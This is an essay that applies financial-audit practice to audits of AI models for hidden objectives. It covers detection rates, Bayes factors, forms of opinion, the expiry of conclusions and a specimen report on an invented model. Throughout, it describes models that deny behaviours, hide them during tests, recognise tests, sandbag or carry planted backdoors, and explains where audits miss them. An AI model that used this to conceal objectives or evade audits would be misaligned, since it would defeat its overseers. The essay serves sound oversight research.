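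The retraining loop creates another kind of dependence. Suppose each training attempt has a 20% chance of producing a hidden objective, and the audit detects 90% of them with no false alarms. If the attempts are independent, the first model to pass has a residual risk of 2.4%, whether it is the first or the tenth. But nine alarms in a row are evidence that this kind of training produces hidden objectives far more often than 20% of the time. A developer who adjusts the training after each alarm may also remove the sign that the audit detects but leave the objective, which would raise the miss rate with each round. Bowman thinks a developer with excellent versions of all the methods could plausibly repeat the loop thousands of times without much harm, but that one with only two or three methods could go wrong after a handful of rounds.

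Accountants have had a similar argument about their own formula. As Leslie reports, Cushing and Loebbecke objected in 1983 that the risks in it are not independent. Kinney illustrated the problem with gun checks at an airport. Security workers can't say how many passengers would carry guns if there were no checks, because they have never seen the airport without them. Passengers also leave their guns at home because they expect the checks, so multiplying the risk that a passenger brings a gun by the risk that the checks miss it may give the wrong answer. Kinney preferred to estimate the combined risk in one step.

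The same approach works for the prior in an AI audit. The auditor can estimate how likely the finished model is to have a hidden objective, given everything the developer did to prevent one. If that estimate already accounts for the developer's own pre-release tests, the auditor must not count those tests again as one of the methods.

### Nobody has a base rate for hidden objectives

An accountant who audited the wholesaler last year knows which errors turned up then and what kinds wholesalers commonly make. Even so, the American standard that Leslie criticised set inherent risk at one in its formula, on the grounds that the true figure was "difficult and potentially costly to quantify".

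AI auditors have no comparable history. Bowman wrote in his essay that there had been essentially no natural cases of misalignment that thorough pre-release testing clearly could not have caught. That is mildly reassuring, but his count could not include objectives that nobody has discovered.

Suppose a developer has audited 20 of its models thoroughly and found no hidden objective in any of them. By the zero-error formula, the rate among models like these could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. If the audits detect only 60% of hidden objectives, the limit rises to 23%. The next model will probably be more capable and trained differently, so even this loose limit may not apply to it.

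Two sensible people could therefore start from prior probabilities of 1% and 30%. After a clean result from an audit that detects 90% of problems and raises no false alarms, their probabilities would fall to 0.1% and 4.1%. If the audit detected only 37% of problems, they would fall to 0.6% and 21%. An auditor who reports a single residual probability has chosen one prior over the other without evidence.

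### Reporting the factor and leaving the prior to the reader

The auditor can avoid choosing by reporting how much a clean result should change the reader's mind. This is simplest in odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. A prior of 20% is odds of 0.25, or one to four. A clean result multiplies the odds of a hidden objective by a factor that depends only on the two error rates:

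> factor = (1 − detection rate) ÷ (1 − false-alarm rate)

For an audit that detects 90% of real problems and wrongly flags 20% of sound subjects, the factor is 0.10 ÷ 0.80, or 0.125. The odds fall from 0.25 to 0.031, which is equivalent to the 3.0% probability calculated earlier. A reader who started at 5% would end at 0.7%, and one who started at 50% would end at 11%. A factor of 1 would leave the probability unchanged.

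*The Bayesian Approach to Audit Evidence* (Derks, de Swart and colleagues, 2025) recommends a measure of this kind for financial audits, partly because prior odds are hard to define. In its example, an auditor checks 99 purchase orders for incorrect signatures, finds none, and wants to know whether the error rate is at most 3%. The clean sample multiplies the odds in favour of that claim by about 31. The paper also reproduces verbal labels for these multipliers, in which 1 to 3 is "anecdotal" evidence, 3 to 10 is moderate, 10 to 30 is strong, and 30 to 100 is very strong.

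Dividing 1 by the factor puts a hidden-objective audit on that scale. A factor of 0.125 becomes 8, which is moderate evidence in favour of the model. A clean result from the most helpful tool in AuditBench, which has a detection rate of 58%, would give 2.4 even if the tool never raised a false alarm, and that is anecdotal evidence. Strong evidence requires a detection rate of at least 90%, or higher if the tool raises false alarms.

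The factor is only as accurate as the two rates used to calculate it. Bowman's perfect score in the saboteur trial covers only five models, too few to establish that the factor is near zero. An audit that detects 60% of saboteurs and clears 48% of harmless models would also get five out of five about once in twenty tries, and its factor is 0.83. At 95% confidence, the perfect score is therefore compatible with a clean result that lowers a reader's probability that a model is a saboteur only from 20% to 17%.

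The factor also depends partly on prior beliefs, such as how likely Derks and colleagues thought each error rate was before they calculated their factor of 31. In an AI audit, quoting a single detection rate assumes that the mix of real hidden objectives matches the mix of planted ones.

Giving a separate factor for each kind of concealment solves much of this. If the invented Acme Coder rates are accurate and there are no false alarms, the factor is 0.10 for behaviours the model doesn't conceal and 0.65 for those it denies. The auditors have no rate for behaviours that disappear during tests, so a cautious reader would use 1.

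Suppose a board member's prior of 20% consists of 10% for an unconcealed behaviour, 8% for a denied one and 2% for one that disappears in tests. Multiplying each part by its factor leaves 1.0%, 5.2% and 2.0%, a total of 8.2%. The formula then divides 8.2% by the sum of 8.2% and the 80% chance that the model has no such behaviour, which gives a residual risk of 9.3%. The two concealed kinds made up half of the board member's estimated risk before the audit and make up 88% after it, so a second audit of the same kind would reduce the risk much less than the first.

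### The objection that the numbers are falsely precise

A residual risk of 9.3% depends on three guesses about the prior and on rates from 40 planted models, though it looks like a measurement. People who quote the figure in a board paper will probably leave out the guesses. Accountants have long had similar doubts about the audit risk model. *The development and evaluation of risk-based audit approaches* summarises the criticisms, including that the model's components are complex, interdependent and hard to assess. Practitioners therefore prefer words such as low, medium and high. While correcting the formula, Kinney thought the imprecision of auditors' judgements might matter more than some refinements to the mathematics.

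The objection is a good reason to leave out decimal places, but a weaker reason to replace numbers with words, because words depend on the same assumptions and make them harder to see. Suppose an auditor finds nothing and writes that the remaining risk is "very low", meaning below 1%. If the audit has a 90% detection rate and no false alarms, that is true only if the prior was below about 9%. If the detection rate is 37%, the prior must have been below 1.6%. The second auditor was almost certain the model was fine before starting, and the audit added very little to the conclusion, but a reader who sees only "very low" can't tell which audit was done.

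Kinney defended the accountants' formula in a similar way. He wrote that people may misuse it, but that he knew of no evidence that auditors who avoided it took larger samples or did more thorough work.

Rounding removes most of the false precision. An auditor who has measured both error rates can report the factor to one significant figure, give the worst value consistent with the results on the planted models, and show how the factor changes priors of 1%, 5% and 20%. An auditor who has measured only the detection rate can still calculate a best case by assuming no false alarms, and should label it as one. Without a measured detection rate, the auditor can't calculate the factor, and any estimate would only restate the auditor's prior.

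## Writing the conclusion and saying how long it holds

An auditor who has worked out the factor, or knows that nobody can, still has to put the result into words for people who took no part in the audit. Accountants use four standard forms of opinion for this, including one for when they couldn't gather enough evidence to form a view.

### The four forms of opinion

At the end of a full audit, the accountant decides whether they have reasonable assurance that the accounts as a whole are free from material misstatement. If they do, they give an unmodified opinion under ISA 700, commonly called a clean opinion. It states that the accounts "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's finances. If they don't, they give one of the three modified opinions in the IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*. The choice depends on whether the accountant has found an error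 or lacks evidence, and on how far the effects spread through the accounts.

| | Effects material but confined | Effects material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accountant has found an error | Qualified opinion: fair "except for the effects of" the error | Adverse opinion: the accounts "do not present fairly" the company's finances |
| The accountant lacks evidence | Qualified opinion: fair "except for the possible effects of" the gap | Disclaimer of opinion: the accountant expresses no opinion |

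Effects are pervasive if the auditor judges that they are not confined to particular items, that they are confined to items that make up a substantial part of the accounts, or that they concern a disclosure that readers need to understand the accounts. The Irish audit regulator, IAASA, kept this definition in *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026). CPA Ireland, an accountancy body, describes the line between confined and pervasive as entirely a matter for the auditor's judgement.

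Suppose the wholesaler values its stock at cost, although some of it would now sell for less. If the effect is material but confined to a few items, the accountant gives a qualified opinion and states the amount, or explains why they couldn't calculate it. If the wholesaler leaves a large subsidiary out of its group accounts, the accountant gives an adverse opinion because almost every figure is wrong. If a fire destroys the sales records and nothing can replace them, the accountant disclaims an opinion.

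Managers can also create a gap in the evidence, for instance by stopping the accountant from watching a stock count or writing to customers. The accountant must then ask them to lift the restriction, tell the board if they refuse, and look for another way to get the evidence. Missing one procedure doesn't matter if another provides enough evidence. If none does and the possible effects on the accounts are pervasive, the accountant must withdraw from the audit or, where that isn't possible, disclaim an opinion. An AI auditor who loses access to the training logs halfway through an audit could follow the same steps.

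### Why a disclaimer is not a clean opinion

Two accountants can both find no errors and still have to write different conclusions. The first picks 60 invoices at random from a complete list of the year's 4,000 and matches each to a delivery note. The second arrives after a fire and matches a box of 60 surviving invoices. The first has evidence about the whole year, but the second has evidence only about those 60, because nobody knows why they survived.

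The IAASB's rules on wording prevent a report that gives no opinion from sounding like one that does. The accountant must state that they express no opinion and explain why. They write that they were "engaged to audit" the accounts, because they can't claim to have audited them. They can't describe their evidence as sufficient, and unless the law requires it they can't add the usual section on key audit matters, the topics that took most of their attention. The IAASB is concerned that this section would make the accounts look more credible than they are. But the accountant must still report any other problem that would have led to a modified opinion.

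A disclaimer also differs from a report on agreed-upon procedures. An accountant issues a disclaimer after trying to form an opinion and being unable to. Nobody asks for an opinion in an agreed-upon procedures engagement, so readers can't infer anything from its absence.

The test of pervasiveness is useful when an audit for hidden objectives finds nothing. If the auditors tested only in English, the gap is confined to other languages, and they could fairly add an "except for" clause to their conclusion. If they don't know how often the model recognises a test, the gap affects all their behavioural results. By the IAASB's logic, an audit that relies on behaviour alone should then end in a disclaimer, however many clean transcripts it produced.

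Almost every capable model would get a disclaimer, so the disclaimers wouldn't help a board compare two models. That is a real drawback, but softer wording would only hide the gap in the evidence. The auditor can instead add evidence that the model can't easily control, such as its training data, or make a narrower claim that the evidence supports.

### How developers word clean results now

AI developers write most of the published conclusions about their own models. These documents are like a company's accounts, and an outside review of them is the closest equivalent to an audit opinion. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote such a review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report of October 2025.

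The full report (Anthropic, 2025) covers the risk that Claude Opus 4 would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe through its own misaligned actions. It leaves out deliberate misuse by people and lesser faults such as flattery. Anthropic examined nine routes to catastrophe, including planting backdoors in code and poisoning the training data of later models. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025), the work took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people.

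Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible". The team could not agree on a precise probability because it didn't understand the routes to harm well enough. Bowman and colleagues chose the title "risk report" to avoid implying that the risk met a threshold fixed in advance. Accountants fix a benchmark in advance when they set materiality, but the pilot report has no benchmark for "very low".

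METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) graded each of Anthropic's claims on its reasoning and on the information supplied. An issue is "critical" if it makes METR significantly disagree with the key conclusion, and "non-critical" if it is significant but doesn't affect that conclusion. METR found no critical issues. The review's last version lists nine minor and three significant issues, down from 17 and six in an earlier version, partly because Anthropic revised its report in response.

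One significant issue was that Opus 4 might recognise tests without mentioning it in its written reasoning, which would weaken the alignment assessment that Anthropic relied on. METR thought this was unlikely to lead to significant risk because Opus 4 had limited abilities. Anthropic describes its findings about abilities, alignment and safeguards as all necessary to its conclusion, but a model that recognises tests could distort the first two together. In financial audits, the IAASB requires an auditor in a similar situation to disclaim an opinion. This applies in extremely rare cases, when the auditor has enough evidence on each of several uncertainties but their interaction makes it impossible to form an opinion. METR's argument that the interaction mattered little because Opus 4 was weak gets harder to make with each stronger model.

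METR read the unredacted report, asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, and put follow-up questions to its staff. Anthropic had first indicated that its training put negligible pressure on the content of the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR could interview only one employee and could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computation went into training. It also judged that earlier trials on planted objectives did little to show whether Anthropic would catch subtle or rare misalignment.

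METR's verdict resembles an unmodified opinion, since METR agrees with the conclusion without any "except for". The work behind it was closer to limited assurance, because METR relied mainly on documents, enquiries and earlier measurements. METR is also inconsistent about the level of risk, which it agrees is "low" in its summary and "very low" in its detailed assessment.

Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication under a nondisclosure agreement, and METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions or tone. Accountants also show the board the wording of a modified opinion in advance, so that the company can correct facts or supply evidence, but the company cannot veto it. METR has since moved closer to that practice. The companies in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had no right to approve publication, although METR cautions that the pilot was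 not designed to provide robust accountability.

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests and their results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, gives alignment risk as "very low" in its summary. Anthropic chose this rating because it had rated an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, as very low risk, and Opus 5 is no more capable overall and showed no new worrying tendencies. The summary also reports a nearly clean result from monitoring the model's use inside the company. Fewer than 0.01% of the outputs checked contained attempts to get round safety filters or network restrictions, or to access services illegitimately, and the monitoring found no deliberate underperformance, malicious actions or evasion of oversight.

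That percentage allows for up to 100 cases per million outputs, and the summary doesn't give the number of outputs or the share of such cases that the monitoring would catch. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic devotes a section to the reliability of its alignment assessment, which is good practice.

| | Pilot report (conclusion) | METR's review of it | Opus 5 card (summary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Catastrophe through the model's own actions, by nine routes | The same claims, plus the redactions | Overall alignment risk, compared with an earlier model |
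| Effort | Six months, hundreds of people consulted | About ten weeks, one employee interviewed | Types of test, no hours |
| Detection rate | None | None, and doubts about the trials on planted objectives | None |
| Residual risk | "Very low but not negligible" | Agrees, using both "low" and "very low" | "Very low" |
| Nearest accounting form | The company's own accounts | Unmodified opinion on limited work | The company's own accounts |

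### Whether "very low" has a fixed meaning

Anthropic has used the label "very low" for risks that it considers different. In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 called alignment risk "very low", but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in the commentary *Claude Opus 5*, quotes a similar statement from the Opus 5 card, which calls the risk "very low" but higher than for models released before Claude Mythos Preview. Readers can tell that the risk had risen, but not by how much or how close it was to the next label.

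In August, Anthropic raised its general rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In the September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic repeats the new rating and attributes the change to increased uncertainty after the incidents.

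A rating can rise because the company thinks harm is more likely or because it is less sure of its own estimate. In the first case the board might restrict the model, and in the second it might pay for a better audit, but it can't tell from a one-word rating which case it faces. None of the statements quoted here includes a range of probabilities, so nobody outside the company can check whether a rating was right.

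Other fields have written such scales. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "very unlikely" as a probability of 0–10%. AI developers could easily copy the method, but they would need lower numbers, because a 10% risk of catastrophe is enormous. Before its next assessment, a developer could publish a table that gives each label a probability range and a time period, such as the chance of a catastrophe per year of use. If it can't agree on ranges, as happened with the pilot report, it should at least say whether a new rating is higher or lower than the last one and why, as Anthropic did in September.

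### Declined assessments

Some assessors decide not to give a conclusion. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reportedly decided not to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

How much a reader learns from an assessor's refusal to give a conclusion depends on what the assessor publishes about it. If the assessor explains that the model recognised so many tests that the results meant little, the refusal is equivalent to a disclaimer of opinion and should worry the reader more than a weak clean result. If the assessor ran out of time, the refusal is closer to an audit that never took place. If nobody mentions the refusal, a reader who sees only the completed assessments will think the evidence is better than it is.

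Auditors can settle this in the engagement letter by requiring the developer to disclose any refusal and the auditor's reason for it, in the auditor's own words. Developers may dislike the clause, but without it a developer could approach five assessors and publish only the conclusions of the two who were satisfied.

### How conclusions expire in finance

An accountant's opinion covers accounts for a stated period and is dated the day the accountant signed it. Facts that emerge later either concern new events or show that the accounts were already wrong.

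Suppose the accountant signs the wholesaler's December accounts in March, and a customer who owes £300,000 went bankrupt in February. The accountant has to look for events like this up to the date of signing, and the bankruptcy may show that the debt was already worthless in December. If a warehouse floods in May, that is a new event, so the opinion on the December accounts still stands, although the business is now worth less.

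In June the accountant learns that 400 of last year's invoices were fake. After signing, accountants have no duty to keep looking, but they must act if they learn of a fact that might have changed their report. The accountant asks the company to correct the accounts and issues a new report on the corrected version. If the company refuses, the accountant tries to stop people relying on the old opinion. In the United States, a listed company that decides investors should no longer rely on its earlier accounts has four business days to announce it.

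Technology suppliers get a different kind of report, called SOC 2, in which an accountant examines controls such as who can log in to a system and who reviews the logs. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months, and lists the accountant's tests and any failures. A customer who reads the report three months after the period ended gets no evidence from it about those three months. Suppliers often fill the gap with a signed "bridge letter" stating that they know of no important changes since the period ended, but no accountant has checked the letter.

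Most hidden-objective audits resemble a Type 1 report, because they examine one version of a model over a few days or weeks. Monitoring real use, as Anthropic did with Opus 5, is closer to Type 2. Rating a new model by comparison with an older one is partly like a bridge letter, although Anthropic also ran new alignment tests on Opus 5. Any mistake in the older rating carries over to the new one.

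### How conclusions expire for AI models

Both kinds of later fact have already affected AI risk ratings. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the August 2026 risk report also revised an earlier rating for chemical and biological weapons, after Anthropic discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous requests. Like the fake invoices, the gap already existed when Anthropic issued the earlier rating, so the rating was too favourable from the start.

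The rating for Opus 5 lasted about three weeks. Anthropic's risk reports cover all its models at the time of publication, so the "low" rating of mid-August apparently replaced the "very low" rating of 24 July. Anthropic had changed how much it trusted its evidence, and its explanation doesn't mention any change in Opus 5.

A fixed expiry date would have come far too late in either case. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state the assumptions they depend on and lapse automatically when one of those assumptions fails. They warn that a conclusion about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks. They would combine periodic deep audits of things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, with reviews after major releases or incidents and automated monitoring of the rest.

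The pilot report comes close to this proposal. Anthropic lists the claims that its conclusion depends on, with an example for each of what would undermine it in the absence of further investigation. Some examples concern the model:

- The company deploys a newly fine-tuned model for broad use without repeating at least part of the audit. Very small "patch" training runs are exempt if they use less than 5% of the computation that went into fine-tuning the audited model and the company does not expect them to change its alignment.
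- A new model has at least five times as many episodes of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), or gains from its initial training equivalent to a fivefold increase in computation.
- A new model does much of its reasoning in a form that people can't read, and performs at least about as well as Opus 4.

The conclusion also comes into doubt if researchers build a planted model that gets past the full set of audit methods, if an audited model attempts something seriously harmful and unexpected, or if the company uses a model in a sensitive setting where fewer than 25 technical staff can see what it does. Anthropic applied these conditions to its later models and found that the report covered Opus 4.1 but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5.

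The list is the best published example of a conclusion that states its own limits. Its weakest part is the 5% exemption, because the amount of computation doesn't reliably predict how much behaviour changes. Sheshadri and colleagues planted behaviours with as few as 6,000 conversations, and in the sandbagging game a single worked example often restored a model's full performance. Anthropic notes that small amounts of fine-tuning can significantly change alignment, which is presumably why the exemption has a second condition. But that condition relies on what the developer expects, and the audit is meant to find changes the developer doesn't expect.

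### Which changes should end a clean result

The following rules are stricter about small changes and make restoring the conclusion less work. In the first four cases, the conclusion was sound but no longer applies. In the last three, it was already weaker than it looked when the auditor signed it.

| Change | Effect on the clean result | What restores it |
|---|---|---|
| Any further training | Ends for the new checkpoint, stands for the old one | Repeat the automated tests, and the full audit after substantial training |
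| New instructions, tools or filters | Ends for the new configuration | Repeat the automated tests in that configuration |
| New kind of user, language or task | Ends for the new use | Write and run scenarios for that use |
| The developer trains on the auditor's scenarios or triggers | Ends for every later version | Test with new scenarios that the developer hasn't seen |
| A planted model defeats the audit | Suspended for every model that had the same audit | Measure the detection rate again and recalculate |
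| An audited model does something the audit should have caught | Suspended for that model and its close relatives | Find out why the audit missed it |
| The developer supplied the wrong model or incomplete records | Withdrawn from the date of issue | Start a new audit |

The first two rows are less burdensome than they look, though developers will object that they adjust their products every week and that nobody will pay for a conclusion that lapses so often. Once the auditors have built 300 automated scenarios, rerunning them on a new version takes little human time beyond reading the highest-scoring transcripts. The auditor and the developer can also agree in advance on which changes are harmless, such as a new greeting. A lapse means only that nobody has checked the new version, not that the model has become dangerous.

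The auditor should also set a fixed end date, perhaps six months away, though the exact length is arbitrary. A model whose weights don't change doesn't become outdated the way accounts do, but the auditor relies on the developer to report changes, and an end date limits the damage if the developer forgets. Some triggers may also depend on time. A model that behaves well until it reads about a particular event would pass every test before that event.

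Readers also need a way to learn that a conclusion no longer holds. Anthropic puts dated lists of corrections at the front of its documents. Most of the entries in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 are small, such as a score changed from 70.7% to 70.6%. A more important correction came three days after Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, when it clarified that its attack tests had covered one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system. Anyone who read only the first version would still believe the broader claim.

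METR ties each opinion to a dated document. It first reviewed the 11 February version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, in which Anthropic again called the risk "very low but not negligible" (METR, 2026). When Anthropic sent a revised text on 3 March, METR wrote a second review, which lists what it had received by then, including five passages missing from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026). It promised another review if the final text changed in a way that affected its opinion, and made the same promise in a later review of Anthropic's claims about automated research (METR, 2026).

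An auditor of hidden objectives could also keep a public page that lists each conclusion as current, lapsed, suspended or withdrawn, with the date and the reason. The report would give the page's address next to the signature.

### A specimen conclusion

This sample conclusion is for the invented audit of Acme Coder 3.2. It uses the invented detection rates from the section on concealment and adds 20 unmodified copies of the model, none of which the auditors flagged.

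> Between 1 and 4 June we spent two person-days looking for the three behaviours defined in Annex A in Acme Coder 3.2, using the instructions and tools of Acme's public coding assistant. Acme did not give us its training data. We found none of the behaviours in 300 independent scenarios. If we recognised every instance, they occur in at most 1% of such scenarios, at 95% confidence. We repeated this audit blind on 60 copies of the model. We caught 7 of 20 that an independent team had trained to show a behaviour and deny it, and 18 of 20 that showed one without denying it. We flagged none of the 20 untouched copies. Nothing has come to our attention to suggest that the model shows these behaviours openly. This result should reduce a reader's odds that it does to about a tenth of what they were, or at worst a third. We express no opinion on whether the model shows these behaviours but denies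 them, or hides them during tests, because we missed most of the copies that deny them and had none that hide them during tests. We did not look for other behaviours. This conclusion lapses on 4 December, or earlier if Acme changes the model's weights, instructions or tools.

The "tenth" comes from a 90% detection rate with no false alarms. The "third" comes from the worst rates compatible with the trial at 95% confidence, a 72% detection rate and a 14% false-alarm rate, which give a factor of 0.28 ÷ 0.86, or 0.33.

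Acme Coder's auditors give limited assurance on open behaviour and disclaim a conclusion on concealed behaviour. The IAASB forbids accountants to disclaim an opinion on a set of accounts as a whole and give a clean opinion on one part of it in the same report, because the two would contradict each other. It does allow them to disclaim an opinion on a company's results for the year and give a clean opinion on its financial position, since those are separate subjects. Acme Coder's auditors therefore have to define open and concealed behaviour as separate claims from the start. If they had promised a conclusion on whether the model has any hidden objective, they would have had to disclaim a conclusion on all of it.

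The audit itself took two person-days, but repeating it on 60 copies took another 120. The auditors can use the same rates for Acme's next few versions instead of repeating the trial, as long as the model and its training stay similar. The report should then give the date of the trial.

### A bad version, marked up

The same auditors could have written this from the same evidence:

> A team of leading experts rigorously audited Acme Coder. The model passed all 2,100 of our tests. We are therefore 99% confident that it has no hidden objective. Our audit catches 63% of hidden objectives. Subject to the limits of current science, the remaining risk is very low. Acme Coder is safe to deploy.

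1. *"A team of leading experts rigorously audited Acme Coder."* The sentence leaves out the version, the configuration, the dates, the effort and the missing training data. "Rigorously" is the auditors' opinion of themselves. They should delete it and give the two person-days.

2. *"The model passed all 2,100 of our tests."* The auditors ran each of the 300 scenarios seven times, so they may have only 300 independent results. "Passed" also implies that the graders would have recognised a failure.

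3. *"We are therefore 99% confident that it has no hidden objective."* The auditors have turned a limit on how often three behaviours occur into a probability, and stretched the claim to cover every possible objective.

4. *"Our audit catches 63% of hidden objectives."* This is the average of 18 out of 20 and 7 out of 20. Readers need both rates, the false-alarm rate, and the fact that nobody tested copies that hide the behaviour during tests.

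5. *"Subject to the limits of current science, the remaining risk is very low."* The IAASB bars accountants from using "subject to" in a qualified opinion because it is not clear or forceful enough. Here it replaces the most important limit, which is that the audit missed 13 of the 20 copies trained to deny the behaviour. "Very low" comes with neither a range nor a prior.

6. *"Acme Coder is safe to deploy."* Whether to deploy depends on what the model would have access to, what a failure would cost and what the alternatives are, and the auditors examined none of these. The decision belongs to Acme's board. With no date or conditions, the sentence would also seem to cover next month's version.
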